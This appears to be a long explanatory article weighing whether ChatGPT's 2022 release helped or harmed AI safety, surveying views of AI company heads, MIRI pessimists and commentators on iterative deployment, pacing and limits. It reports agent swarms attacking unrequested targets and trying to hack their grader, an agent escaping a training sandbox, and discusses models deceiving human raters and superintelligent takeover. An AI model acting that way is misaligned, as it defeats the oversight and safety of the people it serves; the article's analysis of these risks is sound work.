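# Did ChatGPT help or harm AI safety? Where informed observers disagree, and why

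## What exactly is being judged when people ask whether ChatGPT was good for AI safety?

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot, to the public on 30 November 2022. It had roughly 100 million users within about two months, and a boom in AI products and investment followed. AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Four years after the release, people in that field still disagree about whether it left the world better or worse prepared for dangerous AI.

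Some of this disagreement is about facts, but much of it comes from people answering different questions. Some are asking whether OpenAI should have waited until the spring to release ChatGPT, while others are asking whether it should have spent the previous years building ever larger language models at all. A person can answer no to both, or care little about one and be furious about the other.

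### What OpenAI released

ChatGPT was a modest release. OpenAI (2022) presented it as a "research preview", a free web page where anyone could hold a typed conversation with a language model, which is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year, and OpenAI had tuned it further for dialogue. The company acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible answers that were wrong or made no sense, sometimes claimed not to know something but answered correctly when the user rephrased the question, and sometimes went along with harmful requests.

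Much of the technology behind ChatGPT was already on sale when it launched on 30 November. OpenAI had an API (application programming interface), which let other companies' software send text to its models and get text back. Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) reported ten months before the launch that the API's default model was InstructGPT, a version of the older GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with the help of human raters. In the week of the launch, OpenAI also gave developers text-davinci-003, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* covered alongside the chatbot. So ChatGPT's novelty was mostly in access. People could use it without writing code or paying, and the conversational format needed no explaining. A release like that can make many more people aware of what AI can do while adding very little to its capabilities, which is one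 reason its effects are so hard to determine.

Hardly anyone at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be such a success. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that a much stronger model, GPT-4, had finished training in about August 2022, and that he expected that model to change the world. ChatGPT was meant to get the servers and software working before GPT-4 arrived in March. Roughly 200 people tested the chatbot beforehand, and OpenAI had to pay them to use it. According to a press account that the software developer Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Many staff who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch.

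It reached a million users in as little as five days, according to Fortune's *ChatGPT fastest growing app in history could revolutionize trading* (2023). The famous figure came in February, when the investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, with about 13 million visitors on an average day. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) carried the bank's description of it as the fastest-growing consumer application in history. TikTok had needed about nine months to get that far and Instagram two and a half years, by the comparison that the think tank ITIF published in *OpenAI's ChatGPT user base has grown faster than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023). The UBS report drew on outside web-traffic data, so the round number deserves a little caution. OpenAI's own figures, which 极客公园's *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026), a Chinese technology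 outlet's anniversary article, collected, run from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 1.2 billion in the autumn of 2026. (Weekly users are a stricter count than monthly ones, so the two 100 millions do not measure the same thing.)

The gap between the office bets and the outcome matters when assigning blame. If the highest guess in the building was 100,000 users, it is hard to argue that OpenAI was reckless and knowingly set off a worldwide commercial race that week. It is much easier to argue that the company was careless and had not thought very hard about what would happen if ChatGPT took off. Whether OpenAI was reckless or careless is a separate question from whether the consequences were good.

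### The vocabulary of the dispute

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Paul Christiano, a researcher who worked on the problem at OpenAI until 2021, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an aligned AI is one that is trying to do what you want it to do. Because this definition depends on what the system is trying to do, an aligned system may still fail if it is not clever enough. People fear the opposite case, in which a very capable system is trying to do something else.

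Alignment work was a large part of what made ChatGPT pleasant to use. A raw language model continues text and has no particular tendency to help. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told Axios that GPT-3, when asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might start discussing gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting what a random web page would contain. InstructGPT answered that people went to the Moon and took pictures so that everyone back home could see.

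The method behind the change is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For ChatGPT, OpenAI first had people write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and trained the model to imitate them. Then it had people rank several answers to the same message from best to worst. It used those rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how highly a person would rate any given answer. Last, it adjusted the chatbot over several rounds towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

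Nothing in RLHF checks whether an answer is true. OpenAI acknowledged in its launch post that this stage of training had "no source of truth", and it also blamed the chatbot's long-windedness on raters who preferred answers that looked thorough. RLHF pushes a model towards answers people approve of, but approval is an imperfect measure of what people want, especially when they cannot judge the answer themselves. RLHF also makes a model easier to sell, so some observers count it as safety progress and others as a boost to the industry, and both descriptions are accurate.

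Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AGI or something similarly powerful exists. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, which might last weeks or years. A single event can affect timelines and takeoff differently, though people often conflate them. For example, a product that brings investment forward may shorten timelines, but it may also slow takeoff by using up idle chips and exposing unnoticed abilities (together, an "overhang") that would otherwise have produced a sudden jump later. Race dynamics are the competitive pressures that lead developers to move faster or take less care than they would without rivals.

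### Costs and benefits

Critics of the release worry mainly that it brings dangerous AI sooner and makes companies less careful. Money, talent and computing power flow towards a technology that has just attracted customers, which leaves people working on safety fewer years to find the answers they need. A developer with a hit product also has users to keep and rivals to watch (Google's response was the first large example), so a two-month delay for a safety test hurts its business more than it would have before.

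The best-known testimony on carelessness comes from Leike, who was in a position to know. He resigned in May 2024, and Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported his complaint that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products." But he described a drift over some years at a company with growing commercial commitments, and we cannot tell from his complaint how much of that drift would have happened without ChatGPT's launch.

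There are three benefits to weigh on the other side. First, more people and money may have gone into safety research once the subject stopped sounding like science fiction. Second, researchers and companies got better evidence about how real systems behave, because millions of users will find failures that 200 paid testers will miss. OpenAI asked users to report such failures at launch, through a feedback form for harmful outputs and a contest offering up to $500 in API credits. Third, the release brought public and political attention, which advocates of AI laws need.

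OpenAI calls its own version of this case iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models to the public so that developers and society learn from each before the next one comes. *How we think about safety and alignment* says that OpenAI had earlier held back GPT-2, a previous language model, over worries about malicious use. At that time the company pictured AGI as a single abrupt moment, and thought the only way to prepare was to treat the weak systems of the time with outsized caution. It now expects a continuous series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the present one. The same document calls the ChatGPT release "a Rorschach test for many in the field", in which people who expected a sudden jump saw harm and people who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn.

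This is partly right, but it is also a convenient way for OpenAI to divide up its critics. Someone can expect perfectly smooth progress and still think that the release made the companies race, or that it sped up AI progress by more than the lessons were worth. Expecting gradual progress makes the learning benefit more believable, but it doesn't offset these harms.

ChatGPT's harms and benefits are also hard to separate, because the same demonstration alarmed legislators and excited investors, and nobody could have shown it to legislators alone.

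### Compared with what?

Calling the release good or bad means comparing it with a counterfactual, some other course of events. Observers use at least three, but seldom say which one they mean.

The most modest alternative is that OpenAI does the same thing some months later. By Brockman's account, GPT-4 was already trained when ChatGPT appeared and was due three and a half months later, in March 2023. If OpenAI had skipped the ChatGPT preview, the public would probably have been surprised that spring instead, by a stronger model. Brockman was recalling this nearly four years afterwards, and it suits OpenAI for the launch to look like a trial run. But the dates are not in doubt, and they mean that a short delay could have changed fairly little.

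In a larger alternative, OpenAI releases no chat product at all and goes on selling its models to developers, while the public hears about them second-hand. What happens next then depends almost entirely on what other organisations do. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted at the time that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind had recently built a chatbot called Sparrow, also with human feedback, but had declined to release it for safety reasons, and that Google was letting people try its LaMDA model only in a test environment. One can read those facts as a sign that public attention might have stayed low for years or, equally, that several organisations were a single management decision away from changing that.

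In the largest alternative, OpenAI never bet on scaling, which meant investing in ever-larger language models trained with ever more text and computing power. That bet produced GPT-2, GPT-3 and the GPT-3.5 series. If it was a mistake, it may well have mattered far more than any product launch. But OpenAI had made the bet years before November 2022 and could not have undone it that month.

The choice of comparison can reverse an observer's verdict even when her factual beliefs and values stay the same. Suppose she thinks that the money ChatGPT drew into AI did more harm than the public attention did good, and that it is somewhat better for people to meet a new technology in a weak form first. If the alternative was a delay until March, the release brought the money and attention forward by only a few months, so their effects are small and the gentler introduction is most of what remains. She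 might then be mildly in favour of the release. If the alternative was a world in which nobody offered the public a capable chatbot for three years, the money and attention count in full, the harm outweighs the good, and she is firmly against it.

The delay seems the fairest comparison for judging what OpenAI did on 30 November, since the company was choosing between releasing ChatGPT and waiting. People who are angry about ChatGPT often have the scaling bet in mind, while its defenders are often thinking of the delay, so the two sides can argue for a long time without discussing the same comparison.

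### Who is arguing

Most of the debate comes from four groups. The heads of the leading AI companies tend to favour introducing AI to society in stages, though they disagree about how ChatGPT's release came about. Pessimists associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned that superhuman AI could kill everyone, mostly see the release as a loss of time that nobody could spare. Empirical alignment researchers, who run experiments on existing models instead of theorising about future ones, gained a capable system to study and a large audience for their findings. Governance advocates, who work for laws and international agreements on AI, care most about whether the alarm that followed the release led to rules.

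These are tendencies, and some individuals don't fit them. Leike is named in the acknowledgments of the post that launched ChatGPT, eighteen months before he left with his complaint about shiny products. On ChatGPT's fourth birthday, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the 2022 version a "bumbling preview" and, as Kanchwala reported in *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), said he had more reservations about the next four years. The same day, he and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They add that OpenAI would rather never build it than give up human control in the process.

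## How do the heads of the leading AI companies judge the release?

The heads of the AI companies saw the effects of ChatGPT more closely than anyone, and they also have the most money at stake in how people judge it. Their verdicts still differ considerably. Sam Altman has defended early release as a way of making AI safer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's laboratory DeepMind, would have kept the technology in the lab for longer. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, has recently written essays about when slowing down is worthwhile. He argues that it wasn't in 2023 but is now, which affects how to judge the 2022 release.

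### OpenAI's case for releasing early

Altman set out the reasoning in February 2023, less than three months after the launch, in an essay called *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. He fears that if a company builds a very powerful system in secret and then switches it on, it will have only one chance to get everything right. If it releases weaker versions along the way, it makes its mistakes while they do less harm, and it learns something about the next system from how people use each version.

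Altman thought that everyone else would learn in the same way. He argued that a gradual transition gives people and governments time to see what is happening, try the systems themselves and write rules, so that society and AI "co-evolve" while the stakes are still fairly low.

AGI might arrive soon or late, and the takeoff after it might be slow or fast. Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest of these four combinations was short timelines with a slow takeoff. A slow takeoff leaves time to solve safety problems by experiment. The preference for short timelines is more surprising. His reasons were that developers seemed more likely to coordinate if AGI came soon, and that there would be less of a computing overhang to turn a slow takeoff into a fast one.

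He also didn't see safety and capability as competing goals. He wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, though he wanted safety progress to increase relative to capability progress. As future precautions, he wrote that developers like OpenAI should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power behind new models.

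If all of this is right, releasing ChatGPT was itself safety work. That conclusion is very convenient for a company that sells access to its models, so each step deserves scrutiny. The early steps are the strongest, since people do learn more from a system they can use than from one they have only read about. But those steps support slow releases as well as quick ones. Only the claim about short timelines gives a reason to hurry, and it has the least support.

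### How fast is gradual?

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) compared Altman's essay to a statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists ask as soon as climate change becomes a real threat. He argued that a company that wants to let society adjust should release one system, wait until people have adapted to it and researchers have learned what they can, and only then release another. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February and was about to announce GPT-4. Alexander wrote that nobody thought society had even partially adapted to any of these.

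OpenAI can answer part of this objection. By Brockman's dates, GPT-4 was finished about seven months before its public release, and a company moving as fast as it could would not have waited that long. Alexander's rule, taken literally, would also stop nearly everything, since society has arguably not finished adapting to the smartphone. But neither reply resolves the objection, because the case for gradual release doesn't specify how long to wait. It is as consistent with a gap of five years as with one of three months, so it cannot justify the three months.

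Alexander guessed at longer arguments for not slowing down yet. If the careful developers are two years ahead of the careless ones, they might do better to keep going now and use those two years just before dangerous systems arrive. The time would be worth much more then than it is now, while the models are weak and studying them teaches little. He also considered the overhang argument, and the argument that an AI will sooner or later do something frightening and people will respond. It would be better for that to happen five years before the really dangerous systems than five months before, and perhaps hurrying now widens the gap.

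Each of these arguments is for giving up time now in exchange for better time later, and Alexander doubted that the better time would ever come. DeepMind had once thought it was establishing a lead, but OpenAI caught up. OpenAI thought the same, but within a few months of its language models, at least Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones. Alignment researchers told him that they already had enough work to do on existing systems. The plan also works only if companies that are hurrying today behave responsibly when the stakes and profits are much larger.

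Nearly four years later, he looks right about leads, because no company is two years ahead. In November 2026 Amodei described a race in which American companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

The argument about alarm has held up a little better. In the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident of 2026, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading their work. No one was hurt, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down, so it alarmed at least one chief executive. He also worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar inclinations could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked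 computers. That would be a lesser catastrophe than the one Alexander had in mind, but 6 to 12 months is much closer to his five months than to his five years.

### The "Rorschach test"

OpenAI's later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, shifts the dispute from speed to whether AI improves continuously. It argues that if AI does, each system is similar enough to the next to teach useful lessons about it, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". This reasoning underlies OpenAI's remark that the ChatGPT release was a Rorschach test.

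Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejected the comparison in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025). He called ChatGPT a "starting gun". In his view, it hugely increased the use of language models and spending on them, brought OpenAI capital and attention, and helped turn OpenAI into a product company. People can argue about whether this was good on balance, but those effects have little to do with whether progress is smooth.

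He is right about this, and the problem is clear from the metaphor. People see different things in an inkblot because it depicts nothing, but whether there was a wave of investment is a question of fact.

Mowshowitz agreed that iterative deployment of the models of the time was helpful on net, given proper precautions, but said a company must use the method partly to find out when to stop. OpenAI now attributes its caution over GPT-2 to a mistaken picture of AI progress, and Mowshowitz thinks this is the wrong lesson. When OpenAI held back the full model, nobody knew what people would do with it. They turned out not to do much, but the company learned this while it could still change course. He expects later models to bring abrupt changes that matter far more, including points where existing safety methods stop working. In his view, a developer who waits for visible harm before reacting to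 exponential growth will react too late.

He also separates closed deployment, in which a company keeps the model on its own computers and can withdraw it, from open deployment, in which anyone can download it. Closed deployment can be much bolder and still be responsible. ChatGPT was closed, so OpenAI could easily have withdrawn it in December 2022, but its rivals would still have known how popular it was.

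Better testing cannot fill this gap in iterative deployment. OpenAI says it may restrict some models to trusted users or controlled settings if they are too dangerous to release widely, or release tools that an AI has developed instead of the AI itself. It also has a Preparedness Framework for evaluating models before release. But these measures are all based on what a model can do. GPT-3.5 could not do much harm, and no sensible rule about model abilities would have prevented its release. The critics mostly object to what other people did after they saw it.

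### Hassabis and the longer stay in the lab

Hassabis comes closest of the company heads to calling the release a mistake. In August 2025 he told the Guardian that if he had had his way, "we would have left it in the lab for longer" (interview reposted in Fanatical Futurist's *Hassabis thinks the AI revolution will be 10x bigger and faster*, 2025). He said the field would have done more things like AlphaFold and maybe cured cancer. AlphaFold is a DeepMind system that predicts protein structures, and his work on it won him a Nobel Prize in chemistry.

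Hassabis's "we" must mean the whole field, because he is comparing the actual world with one in which the whole field held back for years, and no single laboratory could have brought that about. Google and DeepMind did hold back their own chatbots, but that stopped mattering once OpenAI released one. So a person could fully share his regret and still think that OpenAI's decision to launch in November 2022 rather than wait was not very important.

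The scientific part of his wish is easier to believe, up to a point. AlphaFold came before the chatbot boom, so that kind of work did not need ChatGPT. It is harder to say whether researchers would have done more of it without the boom. The boom drew researchers into product work, but it also funded a great deal of computing power that scientists now use.

His later remarks are more positive about the commercial world that ChatGPT helped to create. At Davos in January 2026 he said the "ferocious competition" in AI was unprecedented, but also that commercial pressures were "actually driving the right type of behavior", according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads* (2026). He meant pressure from businesses that buy AI and want guarantees about safety, security and the handling of sensitive data. He suggested that meeting their demands could be a "training run" for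 handling the far greater risks of AI agents that act on their own.

If he is right, the release deserves some credit, because these customers arrived with the boom. Hassabis did not draw that conclusion. Five months later, at a Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) event in June, he sounded less content. He worried about a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories and called for "smart regulation" quick enough to keep up.

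The two remarks are compatible, but together they make a weaker case for the market than the first did alone. A bank will drop a supplier whose model leaks client records. It has much less reason to pay extra to make the supplier's next model less likely to escape human control, because it would bear only a small part of the resulting loss. Customers can discipline a company over failures that they would notice and that would cost them money, but most of the failures that worry people in AI safety are not of this kind. This is presumably why Hassabis also wants regulators.

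He has something to gain from the story about the lab. Google had the technology but not the hit product, and his account presents that commercial embarrassment as restraint and casts OpenAI as the company that started the race. At Davos he said he was "a little bit surprised" at how fast OpenAI had moved to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and added that Google's Gemini assistant had "no plans" for them. This was a fair point about users' trust, and also a dig at a competitor. His position has since become more comfortable, because he can regret the race while Google does well in it. Fortune treats 2025 as the year of Google's AI surge under his leadership.

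Ilya Sutskever has moved in the other direction. He was OpenAI's chief scientist when ChatGPT came out, and after leaving in 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that planned to skip products and go straight to building a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. That is about as far from iterative deployment as a business plan can get. Yet in November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had come to place more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance, because people struggle to imagine systems that do not exist yet and need to be shown them. This was a point about the method, and he was not passing judgement on ChatGPT. It is still telling, since his own company had less to gain from the idea than OpenAI did. (It had something to gain. A founder who believes in showing AI to the public has a reason to start selling it.)

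### Amodei on when to slow down

In the first of his two essays on the pace of AI development, from September 2026, Amodei discusses the pause that campaigners called for in 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release. He thinks the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the time well. He says the models could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

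Suppose the release brought powerful AI forward by a year. If researchers would have spent that year with models like GPT-3, then on Amodei's reasoning they did not lose much. But the race that followed ChatGPT did not end in 2023. If it makes companies more reluctant to slow down in 2026, researchers are now losing the time he considers more valuable. His premises can therefore support either a favorable or an unfavorable view of the release, depending more on when researchers lost time than on how much they lost.

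Amodei's comparison with bacteria is also hard to reconcile with what alignment researchers were telling Alexander in early 2023. They would have preferred to understand the existing models properly before the next generation came out. One told him that the arguments for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did. The researchers were better placed than a chief executive to judge whether they had enough to work on, though perhaps not whether their results would carry over to much stronger systems, which is Amodei's real doubt.

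He changed his mind about speed because of the Hugging Face incident and recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI. He thinks this has made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026. His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Last, the democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders to confirm that they have done so, but he is not calling for a halt.

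The second essay came out on 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. This time Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Lotz reported Amodei's explanation that the company wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on making future models more capable.

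Critics who want a slowdown thought this was tiny. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the new essay, he decided that 85 was closer. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point of greatest danger. At 14 days each, the waiting periods would add twelve weeks. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of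 slowdown. Because America's lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks the country should pause as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international deal.

Outsiders also cannot tell from the essay whether the delay is real, though evaluators inside the company could check. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another answered that an employee would expose a sham after such a public statement. A third pointed to steps that would require a greater sacrifice, such as moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

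Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that this works best for whoever is in front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". OpenAI's iterative deployment has the same problem, because a company that wants to teach the world about advanced AI by releasing it must first build it, and others then try to catch up. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is in effect drawing its rivals into two races, one to superintelligence and one to better conduct. He thinks the better conduct is still woefully inadequate, and if he is right, the improvement does not justify speeding up the race to superintelligence.

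Anthropic held back a chatbot of its own in 2022, which gives Amodei some standing to talk about restraint. But his views also suit his company's interests. Anthropic has built its business in the market that ChatGPT opened, and if a pause in 2023 would have been pointless, his company did no harm by continuing. The laws he proposes would require competitors to adopt measures that Anthropic has already begun to take. The second essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut, and Parekh reported that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading proves very little, but investors do not seem to have considered a six-week delay much of a sacrifice.

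### Has Altman changed his mind?

OpenAI was still relaxed about adaptation in the autumn of 2025. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), the company recalled when machines passed the popular version of the Turing test by holding conversations that people could not tell from human ones. Many at OpenAI had found it strange how ordinary life remained. There were some great new products, but "not much about the world changed". This is a strong argument for gradual release, because people had discussed the milestone for decades and it passed without disrupting daily life.

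In December 2025, Altman said publicly that the rate of change worried him. During 2026 he talked more and more about power. That April, in *Our principles* (2026), he argued that a small number of companies might end up controlling superintelligence unless it was spread widely among people. The German technology site heise, in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), found the tone more conciliatory and more political than before. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* pointed out that he had left out a world with many competing providers. If the remedy for concentrated power is to give everyone access to AGI, OpenAI can supply that access and remain at the centre.

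Altman still held nearly the same view he had written in 2023. "Society and the model will evolve together," he told the podcaster David Senra in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). But he had also begun to talk about slowing down. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reported that OpenAI had asked for an international body that could slow AI development. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported that he said in September that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. That month he also named two ways things could go very badly, which Kanchwala gives as people losing control of the future to AI and power concentrating in one person or company.

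In their anniversary essay of 30 November, Altman and Brockman turn this into a proposal with two principles. The first is that the limits on superintelligence can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are good enough before they pass each capability threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

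The suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the word that actually comes next a probability of one in twenty on average (using a geometric mean), its perplexity is 20, and a better predictor scores lower. OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ" and wants to use it alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is a single number that a company can compute easily, but it is less good as a measure of danger, since two models might predict text equally well while one is much more likely to deceive its users.

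This may retract part of the case for iterative deployment, but much of it applies the old argument. Altman wrote in 2023 that the most advanced developers might one day need to limit their growth, so the new limits were part of the original plan. The new limits also resemble what Mowshowitz had asked for, a way of knowing when to stop. OpenAI still considers it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

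Iterative deployment assumes that people can understand the present system well enough to make the next one safe, but this part of the argument has changed. By Kanchwala's account, the essay warns that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. Releasing and observing such a system would teach people very little. OpenAI's most recent scare happened inside the laboratory, before there were any users to learn from. Constantin reported that the company paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep a model away from other systems.

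OpenAI still releases its models in stages, but it no longer treats staged release as enough to decide whether to build the next one.

The amendment is vague so far. Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, called the amendment "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since OpenAI did stop work in September, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". But if the people who set a limit can raise it as they grow more confident, it will restrain them only if someone else must also be confident before it is raised.

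OpenAI would benefit commercially from shared limits, because it would lose ground if it paused alone but keep its place if everyone paused. Altman also gets to appear as someone calling for restraint, though Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, was among those who noticed that he is himself speeding up AI development. These motives do not make the proposal a bad one, since most workable agreements between competitors benefit the people who sign them.

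None of this is an apology for releasing ChatGPT in November 2022. Altman's "more reservations" are about the next four years, and his new principles would not have stopped the launch, because GPT-3.5 was far less capable than the people using it and OpenAI could monitor it easily enough. Everything else OpenAI released for some time afterwards would very probably have met those principles too.

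## Why do MIRI-style pessimists count the release as a loss, and what do they credit it with?

The pessimists at MIRI accept that GPT-3.5 was harmless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, said in a February 2023 podcast interview that ChatGPT itself posed zero danger. He thought the big advance had come with GPT-3 in 2020, and that ChatGPT had turned the same laboratory work into a product. He was more worried about the money investors were putting into AI. He said most of it would achieve nothing, but that even 1% of $10 billion can achieve a lot.

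MIRI's strategy statements mention the release only in passing, and Yudkowsky's best-known article, which TIME published in March 2023, does not mention ChatGPT. The pessimists' verdict on the release is therefore partly inferred from their general argument about superhuman AI.

### The argument

Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. He wrote that survival is possible in principle but would take precision, preparation and new scientific insights, and probably a different kind of AI. Developers today adjust an enormous array of numbers until a model's outputs look right, and nobody can yet tell from those numbers what goals the finished system has. If it has goals people don't want, and it is far better than they are at planning and inventing technology, it will use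 the planet for its own purposes. It would not need to hate people to kill them, since they would be in the way or useful as raw material.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case at length in a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Interviews about the book covered why AI is harder to control than ordinary software (Mounk, *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*) and how the United States, China and other countries might join together to stop it (Bateman and Soares, 2025). The title's claim applies to well-meaning companies too, so if it is right, it is little comfort that the leading company is more careful than its rivals.

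Engineers usually learn to make things safe by watching them fail. Yudkowsky thinks this will stop working with AI, because if a system can overpower humanity and tries to, nobody will survive to learn from the failure. Any alignment method would therefore have to work on the first such system, and he thinks that getting ready could very reasonably take thirty years or more. He also doesn't expect a medium-sized disaster to come first and serve as a warning. In the February interview, he predicted that superintelligence would kill everyone before weaker AIs had killed a million people.

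OpenAI's answer to this problem is iterative deployment. Altman showed Soares a draft of *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, which said that OpenAI had to release weaker systems to avoid a "one shot to get it right" scenario. Soares set his notes on the draft beside the final wording in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*. He answered that releasing weaker systems would not help with the one-shot problems he expected, and that the argument looked to him like a rationalization for continuing the enjoyable work of making AI more capable. Altman changed "avoid" to "minimize" in the published essay. Soares had the impression that Altman had reworded the essay to allow for more views without changing his own mind on anything important.

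In his essay, Altman also cited ChatGPT and InstructGPT as early examples of better-aligned models. Soares said only that this approach would leave out much of the work needed to stop AI from killing everyone.

He did not spell out why, but the likely reason is that a weak model cannot take over anything, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what it would do if it could. Under RLHF, a system much cleverer than its raters could give them the answers they like for as long as it needed their approval, whatever its real goals. Yudkowsky similarly said that the work of stopping chatbots from threatening their users only looked related to the problem that worried him, though he granted that both are about getting an AI to do what people want.

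MIRI-style pessimists count the release as a loss because it drew money and talent into AI. Yudkowsky has compared AI to a nuclear weapon that anyone can make from laundry detergent. A small pile of detergent produces gold, but a large enough pile ignites the atmosphere, and nobody can calculate how large that is. He said people can run ChatGPT as often as they like without igniting anything, but the laboratories were assembling bigger piles. If the analogy is right, releasing a harmless product could still be a disaster, because it showed the whole world how valuable AI could be.

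In TIME, Yudkowsky complained about Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who had boasted in February 2023 that the new Bing made Google dance. Bing's chatbot used OpenAI's technology, so it is fair to read the passage as a complaint about the race that ChatGPT set off, though he doesn't say so there. He was blunter in a follow-up to the podcast interview, where he blamed OpenAI for creating hype, drawing resources into the field and spurring Google to act.

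Defenders of the release can point out that safety research grew as well, but Soares's comments imply that it would have had to grow much more than capabilities research. He thought capabilities were already so far ahead that, even if companies had stopped improving them, there would have been many years of alignment work to catch up on, such as learning to see what goes on inside the models. He also thought everyone would die if developers kept the existing ratio of capability progress to alignment progress, or even improved it slightly.

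The field's pace may have contributed to the end of one of MIRI's own projects. In November 2021, MIRI announced a bounty of more than a million dollars for a new type of data set, meant for training models to show more of their inner workings. It gave up on the project in 2024, explaining in its *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that the field had moved on and that a data set it could have used in 2022 might be no use two years later. But MIRI had also failed to find anyone to build an organisation around the idea, so the project might have ended even in a slower field.

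### What they wanted from OpenAI

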